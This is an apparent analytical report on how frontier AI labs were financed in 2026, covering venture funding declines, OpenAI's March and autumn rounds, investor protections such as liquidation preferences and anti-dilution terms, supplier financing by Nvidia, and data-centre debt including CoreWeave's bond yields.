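Individual themes fared much worse, according to Huxiu's figures, which are in 2025 dollars. Funding for business software that automates office tasks fell 86%, from $5.1 billion in 2021 to an average of less than $700 million a year over the next two years. Medical AI funding fell by 75% over the same period. Computer vision funding, which had peaked a year earlier, fell by 67%. In 14 of the 84 cases where the study could compare a theme's funding with the year before, funding fell by more than half.

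The evidence that AI as a whole is resilient is weak. The yearly totals for all AI start in 2013, so they cover only one serious downturn, and large language models attracted a surge of investment just as it ended. The totals also don't show whether the same investors moved from one theme to another or some left AI while others arrived.

Investors might have fewer alternatives in the next downturn. AI received 35.3% of US venture funding in 2021 and 82.7% in 2026. An investor who gave up on self-driving cars in 2022 could still believe in chatbots, but many of today's other AI themes, including chips, computing power and applications, depend partly on demand for frontier models. If investors lost faith in frontier models, funding for these themes could easily fall at the same time.

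Funding for an investment theme may also recover too late for the companies hurt by the fall. Funding for self-driving vehicles dropped from $11.1 billion in 2021 to $1.7 billion in 2023, then reached $18.7 billion in the first eleven months of 2026. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, took 68% of the money raised between 2024 and 2026. Cruise, which had raised the most in the earlier boom, lost more than $10 billion in total and did not survive as an independent company.

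### How one funding round distorted the 2026 totals

AI funding appeared to fall sharply during 2026. *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* (Minevich, 2026) cites a tracker website's figures for global AI funding of $239.1 billion in the first quarter, $153.1 billion in the second and $103.3 billion in the third. That is a 57% fall in six months, close in size to the entire fall in US venture funding after 2021.

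The third-quarter figure is close to one from Crunchbase, a company that tracks startup funding. International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) reports that Crunchbase counted $102 billion for AI, out of $159 billion for all startups.

The evidence for the first-quarter figure is less direct. *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half as AI boom accelerates* (Riley, 2026) gives Crunchbase's total for all startups in that quarter as $305 billion. KPMG lists four very large AI deals that add up to $188.6 billion: OpenAI raised $122 billion, Anthropic $30.6 billion, xAI $20 billion and Waymo $16 billion. The AI total should therefore lie between these two sums. The tracker's $239.1 billion is plausible, but these figures can't confirm it exactly.

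AI funding fell by $135.8 billion between the first and third quarters, and OpenAI's March round was equal to 90% of that drop. But excluding only OpenAI's round would be unfair, because it removes the largest deal from one quarter but not from the others. The table below shows two fairer comparisons. The largest round in the second quarter was Anthropic's, at $65 billion. The largest in the third were Databricks' and Safe Superintelligence's, at $5 billion each.

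| Global AI funding, 2026 ($ billion) | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Change, first to third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker's total | 239.1 | 153.1 | 103.3 | Down 57% |
| Without each quarter's largest round | 117.1 | 88.1 | 98.3 | Down 16% |
| Without any round of $10 billion or more | 50.5 | 76.1 | 103.3 | Up 105% |

The last row excludes the four first-quarter deals, Anthropic's second-quarter round, and a $12 billion round by the AI startup Prometheus that KPMG (2026) lists. If the tracker counts Waymo as a transport company, the first-quarter figure should be $66.5 billion and the rise 55%. Either way, funding outside the giant rounds grew while the overall total fell.

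Other figures also suggest that funding had become more widely spread. A record 27 companies raised $1 billion or more in the third quarter, up from 16 in the second and 14 in the first. European startups had their best funding quarter in four years (Dina, 2026, *AI startups drive Europe’s best funding quarter in four years*). Worldwide venture funding reached a record $698.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier (Kommersant, 2026, *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд*).

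These totals aren't enough to tell whether a frontier lab could still raise tens of billions of dollars. No company raised more than $5 billion in the third quarter, but OpenAI and Anthropic had raised $217 billion between them in the first half of the year and may not have needed more. OpenAI's trouble filling its smaller autumn round is stronger evidence that investors were reluctant, because the company was asking for money.

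The autumn sell-off in AI shares can't explain the drop in funding either, because the sell-off began after the third quarter ended. Any effect on private funding should appear in figures for the fourth quarter or later.

Early counts of venture deals can be too low because small deals often reach the databases late. In April, KPMG counted 8,464 deals worldwide for the first quarter, but by July its count for that quarter had risen to 10,277. Activity can therefore seem to have fallen in the newest quarter when many of its deals are not yet in the data.

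The total amount of money changes much less, because the largest rounds are hard to miss. KPMG's third-quarter total was $170.9 billion (Financial News, *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter*, 2026), about $12 billion more than Crunchbase's, but both totals were 48% below their first-quarter levels.

### Choosing a planning figure

For a frontier lab that depends on funding rounds, an 80% fall in available money is a sensible severe case. It matches both the internet crash and the drop in rounds at billion-dollar valuations after 2021. Another way to estimate the risk is to assume that funding returns to its level before the boom. US venture funding did so after 2021, falling to a low of $36.3 billion, slightly below the $39.5 billion raised in the first quarter of 2020.

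In the Chinese study, companies developing frontier models raised $29.9 billion in 2024, $93.1 billion in 2025 and $294.2 billion in the first eleven months of 2026. Funding would have to fall 68% to return to its 2025 level and 90% to return to its 2024 level. An 80% fall would still leave these companies with about twice as much as they raised in 2024, although their costs have grown since then.

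For a young company selling safety tools, the 30% to 39% fall in early-stage funding is a reasonable guide to an ordinary recession in which investors are still keen on AI. If investors turned against its part of the AI industry, the 67% to 86% falls in funding for single themes would be a better guide.

These percentages describe a whole market, so they don't translate directly into one organisation's income. When total funding falls by 64%, some companies still raise all the money they want and others raise nothing. A funder supporting fifty groups can plan around the average, but a single company should also prepare for its next round to raise nothing.

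The length of a downturn matters as much as its depth. An American startup that raised enough cash for 18 months at the end of 2021 would have needed more by the middle of 2023, when venture funding was almost at its lowest. With enough for three and a half years, it could have waited until the spring of 2025, when funding briefly passed its old peak.

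## Raising private money when prices fall

A lab that runs short of cash before funding recovers has to sell shares to investors who know it needs the money. Besides negotiating the share price, these investors may ask for the right to get their money back before other shareholders, extra shares if the price falls later, or permission to pay in instalments. Any of these terms can cost the lab more than a lower share price would have.

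### How a private round works

A company usually first looks for a lead investor, who promises a large part of the money and negotiates the price and terms. The lead examines the company's accounts, contracts and technology. Smaller investors tend to rely on that work and buy on the same terms, so a company without a lead may struggle to attract others. Very large rounds often have several leads.

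The company and the lead investor agree on a pre-money valuation and divide it by the number of existing shares, usually counting those set aside for employees, to get the price of each new share. If a lab has one billion shares and they agree on $100 billion, each new share costs $100. An investor who puts in $10 billion gets 100 million shares, or 9.1% of the new total.

The lead investor may also ask for a board seat, regular financial reports, a veto over any sale of the company, and the option to buy enough shares in later rounds to keep its ownership percentage. The two sides write the main terms into a term sheet, a short document that mostly isn't binding. Lawyers then turn it into contracts, and until investors sign them, either side can usually withdraw or ask for a different price.

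At a closing, investors send the money and the company issues the shares. A big round often has more than one closing, so the company can take cash from the investors who are ready and keep the round open for others, normally at the same price. OpenAI did this in early 2026, announcing $110 billion in February and adding $12 billion by the end of March, according to Capital Brief's *OpenAI raises record USD122b with USD3b from individual investors via banks*. Most of the $12 billion came from a group that included the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026) reported.

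### Why so few investors can fund a frontier lab

A venture fund with $5 billion that puts no more than 10% into any one company can invest at most $500 million in a lab. A $30 billion round would need sixty such funds. Labs therefore turn to large technology companies, sovereign funds (which invest a state's money), and growth funds (which buy into companies that already have substantial sales).

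Three companies supplied 90% of OpenAI's March round. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to invest $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). OpenAI also sold shares to wealthy individuals through banks for the first time, raising just over $3 billion. That was about 2.5% of the total, too little to replace any of the three companies' investments.

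Some of these buyers want more than a return on their shares. Amazon and Nvidia sell computing power and chips to OpenAI. During the autumn round, OpenAI was also negotiating for more computing capacity from the United Arab Emirates, whose investors were leading the round, according to Dina's *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (2026). Such buyers may keep investing when purely financial investors hesitate. They also have more bargaining power, because a lab that rejects their terms may lose both an investor and a supplier.

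A large investor may have to borrow the money it has promised. SoftBank was reportedly selling about $11 billion of bonds in the autumn to cover its next payment to OpenAI, according to Dina's *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (2026). If lenders become more cautious about SoftBank, that could hurt OpenAI's funding even if SoftBank's managers still believe in OpenAI.

### What preferred shares protect

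Investors in private companies usually buy preferred shares, which carry rights that the ordinary shares of founders and employees lack. The main one is the liquidation preference, the right to collect a set sum before ordinary shareholders get anything if the company shuts down or another company buys it.

Suppose an investor pays $10 billion for 10% of a lab, and a buyer later pays $40 billion for the whole lab. With ordinary shares, the investor would get 10% of the price, or $4 billion. With a liquidation preference equal to the original investment, the investor would get $10 billion, leaving the other shareholders $30 billion instead of $36 billion.

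The investor can normally give up the preference and take 10% of the price instead, which pays more once the price passes $100 billion. This ordinary kind of preference therefore costs the other shareholders nothing if the lab does well.

Investors with more bargaining power can get stronger preferences. A double preference would pay this investor $20 billion of the $40 billion. A participating preference would pay the $10 billion and then 10% of the remaining $30 billion, for a total of $13 billion.

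An investor's payout also depends on its rank. If earlier investors hold another $40 billion of preferences, shareholders have $50 billion of claims on a $40 billion sale price. If all the investors ranked equally, each would collect 80% of its claim, so the new investor would get $8 billion. The new investor would get the full $10 billion if it had negotiated a place ahead of the others.

Lenders are paid before any shareholder. If the lab owes $35 billion, only $5 billion remains for shareholders, whatever preferences they hold. A preference therefore protects investors less at a lab with heavy debts.

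Most preferred shares also convert into ordinary shares when a company lists on a stock exchange, which ends the preference, so an investor who fears a listing at a low price needs separate protection.

### What happens in a down round

Suppose the same lab has 100 shares. The investor bought 10 of them for $1 billion each, and the lab now has to sell new shares for $500 million each. Investors call this a down round because the share price is lower than in the previous round.

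Some investors have full price protection, or a "full ratchet", which raises their holding to the number of shares their original money would have bought at the new price. Here $10 billion buys 20 shares at $500 million each, so the lab gives the investor 10 more for no payment. The investor now holds 20 of 110 shares, or 18.2% instead of 10%. Everyone else's portion falls from 90% to 81.8% before the lab issues any shares to the new investor.

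The extra shares can push the price down further. If the new investor values the whole lab at $50 billion, each of the 110 shares is worth about $455 million, which entitles the protected investor to still more shares. The adjustments stop when the protected stake is worth $10 billion at the new price. The other 90 shares then divide the remaining $40 billion, so each is worth about $444 million. Unprotected shareholders therefore lose 56% when the lab's value falls by half.

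A milder and more common protection takes account of how many cheap shares the company sells. It treats the investor's original money as if it had bought shares at the price

*P*₂ = *P*₁ × (*A* + *B*) / (*A* + *C*)

where *P*₁ is the price the investor paid and *A* is the number of shares before the new round. *B* is the number the new money would have bought at the old price, and *C* is the number it actually buys. If the lab raises $10 billion at $500 million a share, then *A* is 100, *B* is 10 and *C* is 20. The adjusted price is $917 million, and the investor ends up with 10.9 shares.

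| Protection, after raising $10 billion at $500 million a share | Earlier investor | Other existing shareholders | New investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 75.0% | 16.7% |
| Weighted formula | 9.0% | 74.4% | 16.5% |
| Full | 15.4% | 69.2% | 15.4% |

Full protection reduces the founders' and employees' ownership by several percentage points, while the weighted formula reduces it by about half a point. Full protection also reduces the stake of the new investor, who may refuse to buy until the earlier investor gives up the right. A lab that accepted full protection in a good year may therefore find it much harder to raise money when prices fall.

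### Staged payments and computing credit

An investor who pays in stages can tie each payment to a target and stop after disappointing news. For example, more than a quarter of OpenAI's $122 billion March round was conditional, although OpenAI (2026) described the money as "committed capital". According to Bloomberg, $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion depended on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone. When OpenAI postponed its listing to 2027 at the earliest, it also postponed that $35 billion, unless it could reach the milestone first.

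A condition like this gives a lab a financial reason to hurry. In late September, OpenAI cancelled the launch of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after the model failed internal safety tests. Dina reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company wanted to adjust to a new level of AI capability without the pressure of being newly public. The condition evidently didn't force OpenAI to list in 2026, but it made waiting more expensive. A lab's safety commitments are easier to judge when you know which payments depend on a launch, a listing or a technical target.

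Suppliers sometimes pay for shares with computing credit, the right to use a set amount of their computing power. Suppose a cloud company gives a lab $10 billion of credit for 10% of its shares. If the lab could have bought the same capacity elsewhere for $8 billion, it has in effect sold the stake for $8 billion, and a reported valuation of $100 billion should be $80 billion. Credit may also expire, and it can't be used for salaries, so a lab with plenty of credit but little cash could still fail to pay its researchers.

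### How costly terms raise a headline price

A reported valuation assumes that every share is worth as much as the newest one. If the newest shares have special protections, that valuation is too high.

Suppose a lab is equally likely to sell for $195 billion or $5 billion, an average of $100 billion. Ignoring interest, an investor who wants to break even on average would pay $10 billion for 10% of the lab in ordinary shares, and the reported valuation would be $100 billion.

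With a preference ahead of all other shareholders, the investor would collect the whole $5 billion in the bad case. It would then need only $15 billion in the good case, which takes a 7.7% stake. Paying $10 billion for 7.7% implies a valuation of $130 billion. The reported valuation is 30% higher, although the lab's prospects are the same.

Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) measured this effect in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, a study of 135 American private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They took the rights attached to each class of share from the companies' legal filings. In their model, a company's value moves randomly until the company lists, is bought or fails, and those rights determine what each class then receives. They found the total value at which the newest investors would have paid a fair price, and used it to value the other shares.

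Reported valuations were on average 48% above the model's estimate, and 14 companies had valuations more than double it. Almost half of the 135 companies fell below $1 billion when valued with the model. The headline price overstated the value of ordinary shares, the kind most employees hold, by 56% on average. The investor protections behind these gaps were fairly common. In 30% of the companies, some investors ranked ahead of all other shareholders, in 24% they could veto a listing at a low price, and in 15% they had a guaranteed return if the company listed.

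The payments company Square shows how expensive such a guarantee can be. In October 2014 it sold 9.7 million preferred shares for $15.46 each, at a reported valuation of $6 billion. Gornall and Strebulaev's model puts the fair value at about $2.2 billion. The contract promised these investors at least $18.56 in stock for each share they had bought if Square went public. Square listed a year later at $9 a share and had to give them about 10.3 million extra shares, worth some $93 million, at the expense of its other shareholders.

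The 48% figure depends on the model's assumptions about how much company values move and how long investors wait. The model also assumes that the newest investors paid a fair price, so the method can detect a valuation inflated by contract terms but not one inflated by excitement about a whole industry. Taking 48% off a frontier lab's valuation without reading the contracts would be wrong. Outsiders can't correct OpenAI's valuation this way because the company hasn't published the terms of its autumn shares.

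### Why private prices move late

A private company largely chooses when to sell shares, and so when it gets a new valuation. If prices are falling and it has enough cash, it can wait, and databases will still list its last valuation.

Delayed rounds also distort average valuations. Suppose ten labs have each lost 40% of their value. Three then receive good news that makes up the loss and raise money at their old valuations, while the other seven wait. A database of completed rounds would show no fall in prices, because it would include only those three.

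Existing investors may help keep the share price up because a down round can force them to report losses. If they are raising their own funds, they may prefer to give the company some of the money it needs on special terms.

A company that has to negotiate funding while prices are falling can't avoid the effect as easily. Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) reported in early November that some investors had cut their estimate of Anthropic's value at its coming IPO by 25%, from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. OpenAI lowered its asking price by 11%, from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. OpenAI's smaller cut could mean that private prices respond more slowly, but both starting figures were hoped-for valuations that no investor had paid.

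### OpenAI's two rounds in 2026

OpenAI closed its March round at a post-money valuation of $852 billion, or $730 billion before the new money. The new investors would own 14.3% of the company once they had paid in full.

By mid-September, investors had approached OpenAI about another funding round at a $1.2 trillion valuation. OpenAI thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion, according to a New York Times report cited in Dina's *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (2026).

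| Date in 2026 | Amount | Reported valuation | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | At least $30 billion | $1.4 trillion | Early talks, no signed term sheet |
| 22 October | Up to $30 billion | $1.25 trillion | OpenAI asked for signatures by the end of the next week |
| 31 October | Up to $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | Some investors had reduced their amounts |
| 6 November | $11 billion | $1.25 trillion | First closing |
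| 12 November | $15 billion | $1.25 trillion | Reported amount raised |

Reporters disagreed about whether the $1.25 trillion valuation included the new money. The Financial Times reported that it did, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion*. CNBC reported that it did not. *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026) says that OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, confirmed in a television interview that the figure excluded the new money. Friar was in a position to know, so pre-money is the better reading. With $15 billion of new money, the post-money valuation would be $1.265 trillion. The new investors would own about 1.2% on either reading.

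The $11 billion and $15 billion figures are probably both correct, for different dates. According to Ehsan, up to $9 billion was still to come after the first closing. Friar said the round remained open, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* (2026). Four days after that article, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cited a CNBC report for the $15 billion figure. If that had been separate money, OpenAI would have raised $26 billion, well above its reduced target, but Kitson reported on 2 December that it was still struggling to close the round. Most likely, another $4 billion arrived between 6 and 12 November, leaving up to $5 billion to raise.

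OpenAI's share price rose by about 47% between the March and autumn rounds, so the autumn round was not a down round. The change in share price between two rounds is the difference between the old post-money valuation and the new pre-money one, because both count the shares that existed between the rounds. For OpenAI, these were $852 billion and $1.25 trillion. Some September coverage said the price might double, but it compared a possible $1.5 trillion with March's pre-money valuation of $730 billion. Measured from the post-money valuation, the rise would have been 76%.

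It is less clear how far the fall in AI shares reduced the price. In mid-September, about three weeks before the American share index peaked, investors had offered a valuation of $1.2 trillion, slightly less than the final $1.25 trillion. Friar also disputed that OpenAI had ever asked for the higher price, but the Financial Times, citing documents it had seen, reported that investors had pushed back on $1.4 trillion. OpenAI might well have got more than $1.25 trillion in a stronger market.

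There is better evidence that investors became less willing to supply money, since OpenAI had raised only half of its original goal by mid-November.

Closing in stages also gave the remaining investors time to learn more. Those who paid on 6 November bought before the news that OpenAI had missed its revenue target. Anyone who hadn't yet signed could use that news to refuse to pay the same price.

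### What a lab can do when investors offer less

When a lab raises a small amount compared with its value, accepting a lower price means giving up little extra ownership. If OpenAI had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion before the new money, it would have given up 2.1% of the company. It would have given up 2.3% at $1.25 trillion, and only 3.4% even at March's $852 billion. Investors may limit how much of one company they will own, so a lower price might not have filled the round. But the extra ownership OpenAI would have given up is small compared with the roughly $15 billion it didn't raise.

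The choice is harder for a lab that needs to raise more money relative to its value. For example, a lab that last sold shares at a $100 billion valuation may need another $10 billion when investors value it at only $60 billion before the new money. If the lab accepts that price, it gives up 14.3% of the company, compared with 9.1% at the old valuation. It may also have to issue extra shares to earlier investors whose terms protect them against a lower price, and employees' shares will lose value.

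The lab could keep its $100 billion headline price by offering the new investor a double preference. The investor would own 9.1% but could collect the first $20 billion of any sale. If the lab sold for $40 billion, the other shareholders would get $20 billion, compared with $30 billion if the lab had accepted the lower price with an ordinary preference. If it sold for $300 billion, the other shareholders would do better with the double preference, because the investor would take about $27 billion instead of $43 billion.

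The two offers cost the same if the lab sells for $140 billion. A lab that accepts the harsher terms is therefore betting that its value will double from the $70 billion it would have after the round. Confident managers may want to make that bet, but it is a poor one for a lab raising money because it might not survive. Later investors are also likely to ask for the same terms.

Raising less is a reasonable choice if the lab can cut its spending or expects the price to recover soon. Suppose it raises $5 billion now at a $60 billion pre-money valuation and another $5 billion later. If the valuation has recovered to $100 billion, the lab gives up about 12% in total, slightly less than if it had raised everything at once. If the valuation has fallen to $30 billion, it gives up about 21%. The lab also risks finding no investors for the second $5 billion.

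A lab that waits avoids selling shares at the low price, but it uses up cash. A lab with $15 billion that spends $1 billion a month more than it earns will have only three months of cash left after a year of waiting, and investors will know it. Since a downturn can last for years, waiting makes sense only for a lab that already has several years of cash or can cut its spending quickly.

For a lab that needs the money, a lower price with ordinary terms is usually the safest choice. It costs more if the lab succeeds, but it leaves the other shareholders with more if the lab is sold for a low price, and it makes the next round easier to negotiate. The main exception is a lab whose earlier investors have full price protection. Such a lab should try to persuade them to waive that right before it agrees to a lower price.

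## Borrowing for computing power and relying on suppliers' money

A lab that can't or won't sell more shares can have another company borrow money to build a data centre or buy chips for it. In return, the lab commits to paying to use them for many years. The lab's shareholders keep their full stake, but the lab owes the agreed payments even if its sales fall.

### How a lab gets a data centre without buying one

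Many of a lab's compute commitments are take-or-pay contracts, so the lab owes the money even if it doesn't use the chips. These contracts work much like loans, because a lab that misses payments can end up in court or bankruptcy, but most of the committed amount doesn't appear as debt in the lab's accounts.

A lab or cloud company can also lease a whole building. The developer often sets up a separate company, called a special purpose vehicle, to own the building, borrow the money to construct it and collect the rent. If the project fails, the lenders can usually claim the building and the rent but not the developer's other property, so they care a great deal about who the tenant is.

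For example, according to 赵 in *AI算力融资正被重新定价*, an affiliate of the investment firm Blue Owl and its partners sold $1.1 billion of five-year bonds to expand a data centre near Richmond, Virginia. CoreWeave has leased all 76 megawatts of new capacity for 15 years, for a total of $2.94 billion. The rating agency S&P rated the bonds three steps below investment grade, the level cautious lenders are comfortable with, and cited the reliance on one risky tenant as a key risk. Investors required a yield of 9.25%, about 2.7 percentage points more than on similarly rated bonds.

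The bonds fall due long before the lease ends. If CoreWeave pays the same amount every year, the rent is $196 million a year. The capacity should open in 2027 or 2028, so the owners can expect about four years of rent, or $784 million, before they have to repay the bonds. Roughly $500 million of that would go to interest. Even with no running costs, the owners would have less than $300 million towards the $1.1 billion they owe. They would have to refinance the rest in about 2031, at whatever rate lenders then require.

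The chips usually cost more than the building. A cloud company can borrow against them, which lets the lender seize and sell them if the company doesn't repay. But chips lose value quickly when better ones come out. Yicai's *美联储重磅报告* (2026), a summary of the Federal Reserve's latest financial stability report, notes that chipmakers often guarantee a minimum future value for the chips so that smaller companies can borrow to buy them.

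Private credit funds make some of these loans and can negotiate unusual terms directly with a borrower. They disclose less than companies that sell bonds to the public, so outsiders find it harder to tell how much a project owes and to whom.

### Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio

A supplier can also lend its credit to a customer without providing cash. On 17 August 2026, Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for a data-centre campus in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, a SoftBank-backed developer, will build and own the campus, and OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease. The guarantee helps OpenAI secure that lease, according to *Nvidia swaps credit support for exclusive chip sales* (Hess, 2026). In return, Nvidia becomes the only chip supplier for the first 4.25 gigawatts of capacity, with an option on the other 3.75. Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, according to *NVIDIA Backs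 OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026).

*Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) shows from Nvidia's filing that the $105 billion guarantee covers the value of the data centres, although some reports describe it as a guarantee of OpenAI's lease obligations. Nvidia owes nothing unless OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent. Even then, SB Energy must first look for a new tenant at the same price, and if it can't find one, it must try to sell. If Nvidia had guaranteed a value of $50 billion for part of the campus and a buyer paid $35 billion, Nvidia would owe $15 billion.

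The cost to Nvidia would therefore depend on why OpenAI failed. If OpenAI lost its customers to a rival, the rival might want the campus, and Nvidia might pay little or nothing. If demand for AI fell everywhere, there might be no tenant or buyer at a decent price, and Nvidia would face a large bill just as its chip sales were falling. OpenAI has agreed to repay whatever Nvidia pays out, but it may not be able to if it is insolvent.

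The final deal is much smaller than the one first reported. In July, Nvidia and OpenAI were discussing a $250 billion guarantee and another $350 billion of chip financing, according to *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026).

### How fixed payments magnify a fall in revenue

Suppose a lab has $10 billion in annual revenue. It pays $6 billion for computing and $3 billion for staff and everything else, which leaves $1 billion. Revenue then falls by 20%, to $8 billion.

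| | Before the fall | After, computing bill fixed | After, computing bill cut by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| Computing | $6 billion | $6 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Staff and other costs | $3 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Left over | $1 billion | −$1 billion | $0.2 billion |

With a fixed computing bill, the lab would have to cut its other costs by a third to break even, and those costs include its researchers' salaries.

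A growing lab can get into the same trouble without losing customers. Suppose this lab expects revenue of $16 billion next year and commits to $12 billion of computing. With the same $3 billion of other costs, it expects to have $1 billion left. If revenue is 20% below the forecast, it still grows 28% to $12.8 billion, but the lab is $2.2 billion short. In late November, OpenAI's revenue was about 20% below its internal target.

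OpenAI's commitments are also very large compared with its sales. *The Rot-Bomb Bubble* (Zitron, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI accounts for more than $718 billion of the future revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have under contract. That is about 14 times OpenAI's annualised revenue. Spread evenly over ten years, it would be about $72 billion a year, well above what OpenAI now earns from customers. OpenAI hasn't published a full payment schedule or said how much it could cancel, so the bill in any year could be much higher or lower.

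### Following one dollar around the circle

Suppose Nvidia pays a lab $1 for new shares. The lab pays that dollar to a cloud company for computing time. The cloud company spends 60 cents of it on Nvidia chips and the rest on buildings, electricity and interest.

Nvidia reports 60 cents of sales. If the chips cost 15 cents to make, Nvidia has spent $1.15, including the dollar it paid for shares in the lab, and received 60 cents back. It is 55 cents out of pocket, and whether it has made a good deal depends on what the shares turn out to be worth.

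Borrowing can make the circle much bigger. Suppose a lab uses $1 from Nvidia as the first payment on a five-year, $5 contract with a cloud company. The cloud company borrows $3 against the contract and immediately spends it all on Nvidia chips. Nvidia's $1 investment has led to $3 of sales. The lab still has to get the other $4 from customers or new investors, and if it can't, the lender may lose money.

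The Bank of England found that financing vehicles can borrow against the revenue expected from long-term commitments, and that large companies can be investors, customers and suppliers at once, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026).

### Is supplier financing a bad sign?

Supplier financing is an old practice with sensible uses. The lab in the example may sell what it makes with the chips to customers. OpenAI has large sales, so its demand for chips doesn't come only from its suppliers' money. CoreWeave also has large sales. Its revenue more than doubled in a year to about $2.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and it had a $104 billion backlog of orders.

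When capacity is scarce, a chipmaker's guarantee can also persuade lenders to fund a useful data centre they would otherwise have refused. The chipmaker can judge the risk well because it knows how many chips the customer has ordered and how badly others want them. If the customer fails, the chipmaker can help find a new user for the chips more easily than a bank could.

But a supplier gains from a sale now and may not suffer from a bad loan until years later, so it has a reason to offer generous financing. This financing can also make demand look more independent of the supplier's money than it is. Zitron cites a Bloomberg estimate that $24.1 billion of Microsoft's roughly $34 billion of AI revenue in its last financial year came from OpenAI, in which Microsoft is a large shareholder. By Zitron's own estimate, OpenAI and Anthropic account for at least another $150 billion of orders at CoreWeave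 and similar companies. Zitron is a fierce critic of the industry, but the concentration is a real weakness, because orders are much less reassuring if the largest customers need new investors to pay their bills.

I think the best test is whether a lab could pay for its computing with revenue from customers its suppliers don't finance. If it could, the supplier has mostly sped up a purchase the lab could afford. If it couldn't, the supplier's sales forecast depends on investors continuing to fund the lab.

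### How one default spreads

If a large lab stopped paying a cloud company that had leased a building and borrowed to buy chips, the cloud company would struggle to pay its landlord and its lender. The landlord, having borrowed too, might miss payments on its bonds. The lender would seize the chips and try to sell them, but other lenders might be doing the same, which would push down the price.

The chipmaker can lose money in several ways at once. It loses future orders from the cloud company, its shares in the lab lose value, and it may have to pay out on a guarantee. Cheap second-hand chips also compete with its new ones. An analyst could foresee each loss by looking at a single contract, but would badly underestimate the overall risk by assuming that the losses were independent.

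Chip-backed loans make this worse because the value of the collateral and the borrower's ability to repay both depend on demand for AI. Wang and Chen warned in May that the AI boom would become more fragile if the value of collateral came to depend on rising prices for AI assets. If an AI company defaults, a lender might be able to rent the company's office building to a law firm, but it would have far fewer options for 100,000 AI chips.

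Stock investors already treat these companies as connected. When Nvidia's chief executive resigned in November, CoreWeave's shares fell 13.6%, a day after strong results had lifted them more than 27%, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia, AI stock prices suffer as CEO Jensen Huang steps down* (2026). Nvidia is one of CoreWeave's main backers, though CoreWeave hadn't lost a customer.

The eventual losses could reach people who have never invested in an AI company. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private debt funds hold the riskier parts of data-centre debt. The largest American banks have nearly $1 trillion of exposure to big technology firms, data-centre developers, private credit funds and utilities. Much of that exposure is probably safe, since it includes loans to some of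 the world's most profitable companies.

### What lenders think of CoreWeave

In June 2026 CoreWeave sold bonds at a yield of 9.675%, and it ended the month with $35.6 billion of total debt (EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny*, 2026). In mid-October the yield on its bonds due in October 2031 briefly passed 16% (EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yield Briefly Tops 16% as Earnings Week Begins*, 2026). The average yield for risky American companies was 8.41%, the highest in 18 months (EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise*, 2026).

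A bond's yield rises when its price falls, because the borrower's payments stay the same and a buyer who pays less for the bond earns a higher return. A five-year bond that pays 9.625% a year has to sell for about $79 per $100 of debt to yield 16%. CoreWeave might therefore have to pay 16% when it borrows again, but it doesn't pay that rate on its existing debt. Replacing all $35.6 billion of that debt at 16% instead of 9.675% would add more than $2.2 billion a year in interest, over a fifth of its yearly revenue at the second-quarter rate.

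Minevich cites a Reuters figure of nearly 63% for the chance that CoreWeave defaults within five years. I would treat that as an upper estimate, because analysts usually calculate such figures from the price of debt or default insurance, which also includes a risk premium. But yields on CoreWeave's debt rose even though Nvidia had agreed to buy its unsold capacity through 2032, so lenders evidently didn't think the agreement removed the risk.

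Lenders had been much more relaxed a few months earlier. Applied Digital, which builds data centres, raised $1.59 billion in June at 7% for a site leased to CoreWeave, down from 10% the previous November (Stan, 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*). A lab planning a three-year construction project shouldn't assume its next loan will cost the same as its last one.

### How much AI debt is there?

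Estimates of AI debt differ widely, mostly because they count different things.

| Source | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | Over $305 billion | Bonds from hyperscalers, forecast for 2026 |
| Morgan Stanley | Nearly $570 billion | AI-related debt worldwide, forecast for 2026 |
| Federal Reserve | Over $680 billion | Debt issued for advanced computing, up to October 2026 |
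| Federal Reserve | Over $1.1 trillion | Public debt for advanced computing that borrowers still owe |
| Federal Reserve | Over $3 trillion | Future leases, contracts and guarantees at seven technology companies |
| Bank of England | Just over $4 trillion | Hyperscalers' debt and other commitments together |

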